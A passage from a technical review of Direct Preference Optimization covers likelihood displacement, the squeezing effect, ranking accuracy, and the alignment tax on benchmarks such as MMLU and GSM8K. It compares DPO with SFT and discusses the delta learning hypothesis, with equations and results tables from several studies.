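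E[log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

A KL divergence is never negative, so any move away from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. In experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, win rates first rose as this average fell and only later declined. This displacement is therefore a poor warning sign on its own, at least for summaries, since a post has many good summaries and the lost probability can go to another one. A classification prompt usually has one correct label, so the loss is harmless only if the probability moves to another way of writing that label.

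Once a chosen response starts to lose probability, it seldom recovers. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen responses over four epochs of DPO. Of the responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% had it fall again in each of the next three. This result comes from one experimental setting, but it suggests that developers could detect displacement early by tracking the probabilities of chosen responses as well as the margin.

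### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer another account of where the probability goes. In what they call the squeezing effect, pushing down an improbable response moves probability to whatever was already most likely under the model. It is more useful to treat squeezing as one possible cause of likelihood displacement, although some later work, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treats the two terms as synonyms.

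The effect comes from the softmax function, which turns token scores into probabilities. If z_v is the score of token v and p_v its probability, then for a rejected token r and any other token v,

∂ log p_r / ∂z_v = −p_v

A gradient step that lowers log p_r therefore raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) uses essentially this derivation to show that the most probable alternative gets the largest increase.

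Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the probability of the last one. With a step size of 1, the first three scores rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.09, and the last falls by 0.99. The new probabilities are about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third tokens lose probability although their scores went up, because the first token's score rose by more.

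Ren and Sutherland prove that pushing down one output of a softmax model makes that output less probable and the most probable of the others more probable. They also describe trends that they do not prove. Outputs in between usually lose probability, and the effect is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few outputs or the rejected output was already unlikely. Preference data written by people or other models often contain such unlikely responses.

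The proof leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. When the chosen and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position and the model can adjust each score freely, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every other token. This is why C's score would not have changed in the three-label example. In longer responses, the pushes no longer cancel after the first token that differs, because the later tokens in each response follow different text. Squeezing should therefore matter less for one-token labels than for paragraphs.

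Ren and Sutherland experimented with long responses, taking 5,000 pairs from each of two conversation datasets and training Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of up to 1.8 billion. They tracked the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. All of them became less probable during DPO. To find where the probability went, they measured the log-probability of the model's most probable next token at each position in the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses only from −130 to −90.

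They also tested the explanation by including the rejected responses in SFT, so that these were no longer improbable when DPO began. Other responses then lost probability more slowly. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. These results support the mechanism, though the win rates measure two chatbots' preferences rather than task accuracy.

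Unless the rejected response was the model's top answer, squeezing by itself makes that top answer more likely, so a greedy prediction doesn't change. Accuracy therefore stays the same, though wrong predictions become harder to correct. Squeezing is more likely to reduce accuracy when the model samples its answers, or when the most likely next word leads into repetitive or irrelevant text. Ren and Sutherland suggest this second case as a cause of the repeated phrases that some tuned models produce.

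In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe a related imbalance. A small change in the rejected response's probability affects the DPO loss more than the same change in the chosen response's probability. The ratio of the two effects is the chosen probability divided by the rejected one, so it is 40 when those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.01. They conclude that DPO gradually comes to do nothing but suppress rejected responses. In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it to two responses that appeared in no preference pair.

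The simulation shows that this can happen, but the factor of 40 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from taking the gradient with respect to probabilities. The gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal in size, and both shrink as the margin grows.

### Improvement without a correct prediction

A model's DPO loss can fall on every pair while the model still favors the wrong answer in each one. In a task with two labels, for example, the reference model might give the correct label a probability of 0.1 and the wrong one 0.9. If DPO moves these to 0.3 and 0.7, with β at 0.1, the margin is 0.135 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.628, but the model still predicts the wrong label.

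Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove exactly how far the loss must fall. Let c be the logarithm of the rejected response's reference probability divided by the chosen one's. The tuned model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one if and only if

loss ≤ −log σ(βc)

In the two-label example, c is ln 9, or about 2.2, so both labels have a probability of 0.5 when the loss on that pair falls to 0.589. Any lower loss guarantees a correct prediction in this case, because there is no third label to take the probability.

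Applying the guarantee requires knowing c for each pair, because no single loss threshold works for all of them. The three-label model, for example, reached a loss of 0.547 with a wrong prediction. The threshold also falls quickly as the reference model's error grows. Long responses can differ in log-probability by 50 or more because each has hundreds of tokens. If c is 50 and β is 0.1, the loss on the pair must fall below 0.007 for the guarantee to hold.

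Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a raw probability as the rejected one. Unlike preference accuracy by implicit reward, this measure would not count the two-label example as a success. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already in the right order.

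Publicly released models showed the same weakness. On one set of validation pairs, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 42% of pairs, or 54% after adjustment for response length. The unadjusted figure is lower partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which reduces their total probability. Using the proportions of human raters who preferred each response, Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly optimised model would typically reach 98% or more by either measure.

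This result is less discouraging for classification, because a short label gives a much smaller c than a paragraph does, and the pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hard to learn were substantially longer than the easy ones. Ranking accuracy equals task accuracy only if each pair compares the correct label with its strongest competitor. For free text, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but as the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model learned in pre-training.

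### Responses and prompts outside the data

DPO evaluates the model only on the two responses in each pair. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that different models can therefore minimise the DPO loss. If one model minimises it, so does any model that shrinks the probabilities of all responses in the data for a given prompt by the same factor and spreads the freed probability over other responses in any way. RLHF avoids this problem in principle, because its reward and KL penalty both apply to the responses that the model generates.

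When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single preference pair, the chosen response gained probability, the rejected one lost it, and unrelated responses hardly changed. After one step on a whole dataset, however, many chosen responses lost probability. Under their theory, a response that wins all its comparisons would gain probability at the first step if responses did not affect one another. They attribute the difference to overlaps in meaning, which cause an update for one pair to change the probabilities of responses in another.

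Rafailov and colleagues explain over-optimisation by the fact that many different models can minimise the DPO loss. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset ranks the first above the second once and below it once. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, any tuned model that also does so minimises the loss. Each of the two can have half the probability, or almost none, with the rest going to the third response, which nobody has judged. The researchers then trained a small recurrent network on one pair of sequences. Both sequences lost probability, and some sequences that were absent from the data gained a substantial amount.

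Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula from earlier work on RLHF fits the rise and fall of win rates as a model moves away from its reference:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

R is the win rate, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

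The models partly learned to prefer longer responses. In the smaller models, the change in a response's probability correlated more strongly with its length than in the larger ones. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline in win rate. These findings are observational, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The proof about multiple minima shows how DPO could go wrong, but does not establish that this problem caused the decline in these runs.

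Better data coverage should help. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that theoretical guarantees for DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy the model might adopt. They analyse an alternative that trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses on which the models agree. For problems small enough to list every response in a table, they prove that this method needs good coverage of only one policy.

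The DPO loss has no term for a prompt unlike any in the preference data, such as a request to label a customer message when all the pairs come from conversations. Training still changes the model's answer to that prompt because the parameters are shared. The theory does not determine whether the change makes the answer better or worse, so it has to be measured.

### Evidence from tasks with checkable answers

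Most of the experiments so far measured log-probabilities, rankings, refusals or win rates. Yin and colleagues came closer to measuring task accuracy by training three small coding models on pairs in which the chosen program was correct. DPO lowered the probability of the correct programs, even when SFT on those programs came first. But a problem can have many correct programs, so the lost probability may have gone to other working solutions. Yin and colleagues argue that SFT is enough when correctness can be checked and that DPO may do harm, and they report that SFT was more stable on such tasks.

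*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning. It links this to displacement, a fall in the probability of the chosen responses, on the grounds that few responses to such problems are correct. The explanation is plausible, but a drop in both accuracy and this probability does not show that one caused the other.

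*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations with different values of β, learning rates and training lengths, using models that carry out airline, retail and banking tasks by calling software tools. One configuration improved results in all three areas, another reduced the banking score to 0.01, and a third badly damaged airline and retail performance. The best guide for selecting a model was whether the chosen responses had a positive implicit reward, which was more informative than the reward margin or accuracy on the preference pairs.

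That seems to conflict with the Reddit summaries, where win rates improved even though the chosen responses became less probable. The number of acceptable answers may explain the difference. A post can be summarized well in many ways, but a tool call fails if it has the wrong action or booking number, so lowering the probability of the correct call is much more likely to cause an error.

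## The view that preference tuning costs accuracy

Many researchers expect preference tuning to lower accuracy on downstream tasks. They reason that a model's abilities all depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes its replies more cautious may also impair its arithmetic or reading comprehension. If the preference pairs contain no arithmetic, nothing in the training corrects the damage. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting, a term from earlier work on neural networks that learn one task after another. On this view, the alignment tax is a case of forgetting, and a developer has to trade keeping old abilities (stability) against learning new preferences (plasticity).

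### The alignment tax before DPO

The worry is older than DPO. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) examined whether making a model behave like a good assistant would weaken its other abilities, an effect it called a "tax". It tested a prompt that demonstrated the desired behaviour, and a form of fine-tuning that trains a model to act as if it had received that prompt. Small models lost some ability, while large ones lost little or improved. Neither technique trains a model on preference pairs, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of preference tuning.

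*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reported the first well-known measurements on preference-tuned models. The models trained with PPO scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), a common sense test (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Few of the training prompts resembled these tests. In the reward model's data, only 3.5% of prompts asked for classification and 2.6% for answers drawn from a supplied text. The researchers cared about these losses partly because they give people a reason to prefer a more capable but less aligned model.

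As a remedy, the researchers mixed the PPO updates with updates that raise the probability of ordinary pre-training text. This reduced the drops in score on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three stayed below. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, even with GPT-3 as the reference model. Longer training also brought regressions in runs with three random seeds.

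### Losses on five benchmarks after DPO

The most detailed recent evidence for this view comes from Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*. They applied DPO to two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The preference pairs came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations, which Rafailov and colleagues had used for their dialogue experiment. One set of runs used 42,537 pairs about harmlessness and another used 43,835 pairs about helpfulness. Training updated all the parameters for three epochs, with β at 0.1.

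The researchers then tested academic knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval), science questions (ARC-Challenge), programming (HumanEval) and math word problems (GSM8K). The table shows percent accuracy before and after training on the harmlessness pairs.

| Benchmark | Llama, before | Llama, all pairs | Llama, random 5% | Qwen, before | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
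| MMLU | 68.78 | 65.66 | 67.72 | 73.49 | 73.00 | 73.16 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 74.12 | 79.34 | 76.37 | 73.53 | 76.70 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 79.86 | 83.19 | 89.51 | 88.74 | 88.99 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 60.98 | 65.85 | 84.15 | 84.15 | 82.93 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.57 | 82.79 | 84.08 | 80.74 | 82.34 |
| Average | 76.86 | 71.44 | 75.78 | 81.52 | 80.03 | 80.82 |

With all the pairs, Llama lost 5.42 points on average and Qwen lost 1.49. With the helpfulness pairs, Llama lost 5.35 and Qwen lost 2.31. Both models did learn the preferences. On held-out harmlessness pairs, preference accuracy by raw probability rose from 45.3% to 53.9% for Llama and from 44.1% to 52.2% for Qwen.

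It is less clear that the models lost knowledge. The researchers scored MMLU and ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, and Llama lost an average of 3.4 points on those two benchmarks. They scored the other three on generated text, and there Llama lost an average of 6.8 points. More frequent refusals could explain part of that gap, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Refusals are a less likely cause of the losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, because those scores did not depend on written answers.

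### Which preference pairs do the damage

Kim and colleagues suspected that some pairs do far more harm than others, and proposed three features for identifying them. One is the reference margin, which compares the two responses before any training:

reference margin = log π_ref(y_w | x) / |y_w| − log π_ref(y_l | x) / |y_l|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so each term is an average log-probability per token. If the margin is large and positive, the reference model already favours the chosen response. DPO still trains on such a pair, so the model changes without learning much. If the margin is large and negative, the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, and reversing that may require big changes to the parameters.

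The researchers turned the margin into a risk score that treats positive and negative margins differently. For Llama, a margin of 0.4 scores 0.30 and a margin of −0.4 scores 0.10. They chose this weighting because pairs the model already ranked correctly had turned out to be more dangerous.

Another feature is the difference in length. Let r_w be the average change in log-probability per token of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, and r_l the same for the rejected response. The gap that DPO widens is then

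|y_w| · r_w − |y_l| · r_l = r̄ · (|y_w| − |y_l|) + (r_w − r_l) · ℓ̄

where r̄ is the mean of r_w and r_l, and ℓ̄ is the mean length. Only the second term on the right reflects a difference in how the model treats the two responses. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 300, and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The second term is zero, but the gap still grows by −0.01 × (100 − 300) = 2, which lowers the loss. A model can therefore appear to learn a preference just by making all text slightly less probable.

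The remaining feature is how closely a pair's vocabulary matches that of a sample of general-capability data. Kim and colleagues measured this with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. They argued that pairs resembling general tasks would update the parameters those tasks rely on and so interfere with the tasks, whereas dissimilar pairs would mostly update other parameters.

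To test the features, they sorted the pairs by each risk score, divided them into five equal buckets and trained a separate copy of Llama on each bucket. The table lists the loss of general capability in points, followed by the gain in preference accuracy, measured by raw probability.

| Bucket | Reference margin: loss / gain | Length difference: loss / gain | Similarity: loss / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
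| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The reference margin has the clearest relationship with forgetting, though most of that relationship comes from the last bucket. That bucket caused the largest loss, and the model learned little from it. Length difference shows a weaker trend. Similarity predicts how much the model learns about preferences but not how much it forgets, so the experiment doesn't support the wider view's central claim, that new training causes interference by overwriting shared parameters. The experiment relates data features to benchmark scores and doesn't show which parameters changed.

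The selection method that follows from this work is called BALIGN. It rescales each risk score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three together, with double weight on similarity for Qwen, and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. This requires at most one pass of the reference model over the data, which is much cheaper than methods that compute a gradient for every pair. The researchers compared it with ten other ways of choosing 5%, including a random draw and Selective DPO, which trains auxiliary models and keeps the pairs on which their validation loss is lowest. These are some of the results for harmlessness:

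| Training pairs | Llama: loss / gain | Qwen: loss / gain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| BALIGN 5% | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |
| Selective DPO 5% | 5.41 / 10.53 | 3.42 / 8.91 |

BALIGN caused the least forgetting in all four combinations of model and preference. Its advantage should be largest on abilities the developer specifies in advance, because the similarity score needs a sample of the tasks to protect. A developer who cares about sorting customer messages would have to supply such messages and could not assume that protecting MMLU performance would also protect this ability.

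### How much of the loss comes from the amount of training

Training on a random 5% of the harmlessness pairs instead of all of them reduced Llama's loss from 5.42 points to 1.08. Selecting pairs with BALIGN reduced it to 0.93, so 97% of the improvement over full training came from using less data. The remaining 0.15 points is only slightly more than the 0.12 points by which one of HumanEval's 164 problems changes the five-benchmark average. Careful selection mattered more for Llama's helpfulness training, where the loss was 2.09 points with random pairs and 0.86 with BALIGN.

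In batches of 128 pairs, three epochs on the full harmlessness set take about 1,000 updates, and three epochs on a twentieth of it take about 50. For Llama, those 50 updates produced 81% of the full run's gain in preference accuracy and 20% of its loss in general capability. This suggests that most of the loss came late, after most of the gain. Qwen did not show this pattern, with 43% of the gain and 47% of the loss after the shorter run.

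Selective DPO is a strong counterexample to the idea that accuracy falls largely because of training too long. It used the same number of pairs as the random draw, yet Llama lost as much accuracy as it did with the whole dataset and Qwen lost more than twice as much. Fifty updates can evidently reduce accuracy as much as a thousand if the pairs are of the wrong kind. Selective DPO favours easy pairs, which may include many with large positive reference margins. That would fit the bucket experiment, although Kim and colleagues do not report the margins of the selected pairs.

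Training on the random 5% also involves both fewer distinct pairs and fewer updates than training on the full set. Stopping a run on the full dataset after 50 updates would help to separate the two effects. A developer who sees accuracy fall after DPO still has good reason to try a much shorter run before concluding that preference tuning is incompatible with the task.

### Uneven results across models and benchmarks

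If preference tuning eroded general ability, scores on most benchmarks should fall together. Kim and colleagues found this for Llama, but results from other experiments are more uneven. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a variant of DPO that puts less weight on pairs the model ranks wrongly. To check for side effects, it also tested ordinary DPO on six benchmarks. These included HellaSwag, TruthfulQA (which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and WinoGrande (which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to).

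| Benchmark | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B, DPO | Llama-3 8B, before | Llama-3 8B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 62.1 | 64.4 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
| ARC | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 61.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.0 | 53.1 | 51.7 | 56.3 |
| WinoGrande | 77.9 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 38.8 | 31.8 | 75.7 | 75.4 |
| MMLU | 59.7 | 57.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Mean of the six | 56.1 | 57.0 | 64.3 | 65.5 |

The published averages are higher than these means of the six scores, but they also rise after DPO. In Mistral's average, a gain of 10.1 points on TruthfulQA offsets losses of 7 points in mathematics and 2.3 in knowledge. Liu and colleagues say that both mathematics and knowledge decline after DPO, which is true of Mistral but not of Llama-3, whose MMLU score rose slightly. They regard such losses as a known alignment tax and argue that general benchmarks have little to do with the goals of alignment.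 That may be reasonable for someone building a chatbot, but it is little help to someone who needs correct answers and could not have seen the losses in the leaderboard average.

The same recipe can also raise one model's score on a benchmark and lower another's. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used DPO as the baseline for another variant. Each model wrote eight responses to every prompt, and the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest became the preference pair. After DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K fell from 81.7 to 71.3, while its scores on five other benchmarks changed by at most 0.7 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score rose from 73.4 to 75.5. Its score for following instructions rose by 6.6 points, and its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell by 2.7.

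Mathematics was the weak point for Qwen in this experiment and for Llama in the work of Kim and colleagues, where full training on helpfulness pairs lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 8.6 points and Qwen's by only 0.2. The Llama versions and the preference data differed between the two experiments, so neither family appears to be generally robust. TruthfulQA results are even less consistent. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose by 4.6 points in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and fell by 2.2 in those of Lan and colleagues.

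Training intensity may explain some of the difference in the size of the losses. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Lan and colleagues used a tenth of that, as did Liu and colleagues for Mistral, which they trained for one epoch instead of three. A loss of more than 5 points on the average of five benchmarks is best read as a result of heavy training on HH-RLHF rather than a typical effect of DPO. However, lighter training did not prevent large losses on GSM8K.

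### The losses compared with run-to-run noise

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different scores, and Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs. They used greedy decoding to remove randomness from how answers are generated, but training still has random elements, such as the order of the preference pairs.

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight seeds, using a form of DPO that adjusts for response length and includes an SFT term. Across seeds, the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on one task and 1.6 on another, while accuracy on a labelling task absent from the preference data fell by about 30 points. The standard deviations are a rough guide to how much results vary between seeds under standard DPO, because each task had only 160 test items and the training method was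 different. If five benchmarks varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.9.

By that standard, Llama's 5.42-point loss is far too large to be noise. Qwen's 1.49-point loss could be partly noise, and its 0.70-point loss with the random 5% would mean little on its own. But across the four runs on full datasets, 18 of the 20 benchmark scores fell, two were unchanged and none rose. Kim and colleagues trained 48 models across all methods of selecting pairs, and every one averaged below the model it started from. Those comparisons are not independent, because all the runs for a given model share one baseline measurement, and a baseline that was high by chance would make every run look worse. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain such consistent declines.

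Small differences between training methods are much less reliable. Liu and colleagues measured a 0.3-point fall on GSM8K and a 0.4-point rise on MMLU for Llama-3, and both are consistent with no change.

### DPO compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same data

A fall in accuracy after DPO does not show that the preference loss caused it. The models are often instruction-tuned ones that their developers have already adjusted carefully, and almost any further training could lower their accuracy. InstructGPT lost accuracy after PPO, so the DPO loss cannot be the only cause of such declines. A more direct test compares DPO with SFT on the chosen responses from the same pairs.

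Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, made this comparison in more than 300 experiments, each with five seeds. They used four models of about seven billion parameters, two only pre-trained and two instruction-tuned. The pairs came from HH-RLHF and from BeaverTails, a collection whose safe replies tend to be more informative. All training used LoRA or its compressed version QLoRA, which freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones. The table shows some of the QLoRA results for harmlessness, in percent. BBH (Big-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult tasks scored by exact match.

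| Model and data | MMLU: before / SFT / DPO | BBH: before / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct, HH-RLHF | 53.5 / 50.7 / 52.7 | 38.5 / 35.6 / 37.8 |
| Mistral Instruct, BeaverTails | 53.5 / 51.8 / 52.9 | 38.5 / 36.6 / 39.2 |
| Mistral base, HH-RLHF | 59.0 / 55.4 / 48.4 | 39.5 / 40.2 / 14.9 |
| Mistral base, BeaverTails | 59.0 / 58.3 / 59.0 | 39.5 / 40.9 / 40.2 |

For the instruction-tuned Mistral model, SFT did more harm than DPO. On MMLU, SFT also scored lower than DPO in all 12 published comparisons for the two instruction-tuned models. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned from data similar to the benchmarks, and that SFT on different data pulled them away from it. They also found that adding training examples tended to lower an instruction-tuned model's performance under SFT, whereas under DPO performance improved or stayed about the same. This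 is hard to reconcile with a general rule that more DPO causes more forgetting, although 700 updates on batches of 16 pairs are much less training than the full runs of Kim and colleagues.

DPO can also do much worse than SFT, as it did with the pre-trained Mistral model. Training on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF cut the model's BBH score by more than half and lowered its MMLU score by 10.6 points. DPO on BeaverTails left both scores roughly unchanged. Thakkar and colleagues note that many of the "harmless" replies in HH-RLHF simply decline to answer. A model that learned to refuse would fail any test requiring an exact answer, which may account for part of the BBH drop. Since a different set of preference pairs avoided these losses, it would be a mistake to attribute them to DPO in general.

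The comparison is imperfect because SFT used a learning rate four times as high as DPO's and trained a different set of added parameters. Thakkar and colleagues chose each method's settings by its performance on validation data, so the results compare two reasonable recipes and do not isolate the effect of the loss function. They still make it doubtful that the accuracy losses in instruction-tuned models are unique to DPO. Kim and colleagues did not train their models with SFT on the chosen responses alone, so it is unclear how much of Llama's 5.42-point drop came from the preference comparison and how much from three more epochs on conversational data.

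## The view that DPO can keep or raise accuracy

DPO teaches a model whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, so researchers who defend it expect its effect on accuracy to depend on the pairs. The tuned model should reason better if the chosen responses usually contain better reasoning, but should only become more cautious if they are merely more cautious. These researchers see a fall in accuracy as a sign of unsuitable pairs or overly aggressive training settings. Some also argue that DPO can raise accuracy even when both responses in every pair are worse than what the model already writes.

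### Gains from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two responses, which they call the delta, even if SFT on the better response would harm it.

They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in each response left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO pushed the number of headings in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far past the number in either one.

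The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained with SFT but not yet with preference tuning. For about 265,000 prompts, Qwen 2.5 3B generated every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated every rejected one. The researchers assumed, without checking, that the larger model's response would usually be better, and GPT-4o's judgments later matched 80.5% of those choices. The table compares the result with those from an even weaker pair of models and from Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much stronger models. MATH consists of competition problems, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model judge prefers the answers to those of a baseline.

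| Benchmark | Before DPO | Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | Qwen 3B over 1.5B | Tülu 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.1 | 67.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 39.9 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 79.8 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 71.3 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.7 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 15.8 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Average of 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 59.3 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

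HumanEval scores fell with all three datasets. With the 3B responses, the score fell by 1.8 points, or about three problems, but the score on a version of the benchmark with stricter checks rose from 79.8 to 81.7. This is weak evidence that the model lost programming ability.

The average overstates the gain in accuracy, because AlpacaEval 2 measures preference and rose by 23.9 points. Without it, the mean gain is a little over 4 points instead of 6.2. Qwen 3B was weak on average, but it scored 63.1 on MATH, twice as much as the model in training, so its responses may well have contained better mathematics than that model could write. The smaller pair, Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 0.5B, is a cleaner test because both were weaker than the model in training on GSM8K. They scored 66.2 and 39.2, and that model still rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

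### Why a difference can help when neither answer does

To explain this, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler learner, a logistic regression that assigns one of two labels to each input. The model is a vector θ, and a vector θ* gives the true labels. With inputs spread evenly in every direction, accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between θ and θ*:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(α)/π

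Two teacher models label each input, and training prefers the label of the more accurate teacher, θ_c, to that of the less accurate one, θ_r. When the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel and the student does not change. When they disagree, the more accurate teacher is right more often than not. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

The component of v along θ* equals α_c − α_r, which is positive no matter how bad both teachers are. The teachers' errors also contribute to v, but in a space with many dimensions they seldom align with the student's errors. Geng and colleagues calculate that, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% can improve a student with 80% accuracy.

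The proof establishes the direction of the effect better than its size. In the same example, the cosines are 0.81 for the student and 0.59 and 0.31 for the teachers. If the three models' errors are unrelated, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% and then declines towards 57% as training continues, which is lower than either teacher's accuracy. The gain of 0.2 points is much smaller than Tülu's, so something else must contribute in language models. The loss in the proof also lacks DPO's weighting and reference model. Still, the example shows how the same pairs can help a model at first and harm it later.

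### When the difference points the wrong way

DPO does not always raise accuracy, even when the chosen response is better than the rejected one. Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the gap in grades up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. Two datasets lowered the average score, the ones that paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from either the 32B or the 14B model. The chosen and rejected responses both became less probable during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was suppressing rejected responses that were much better than anything the model would have written itself.

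Preference pairs can also differ in ways nobody intended. Qwen 3B is easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into answering unsafe requests. After DPO on pairs of responses from these two models, Tülu's average score on three tests of resistance to such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that relying on one fixed pair of models to write the responses can remove most of the benefit. They took a dataset of responses written by many models and judged by another, kept the prompts, and replaced the responses with chosen ones from Qwen3-4B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the original data raised each of six models' average scores across seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. With the fixed pair, the changes ranged from −3.0 to +1.6 points, and three models ended below their starting scores.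 Four other fixed pairs, tested on four of the models, almost always produced gains of less than a point.

Their explanation is that a fixed pair makes style an easy shortcut. If a feature such as bold text appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones, a classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

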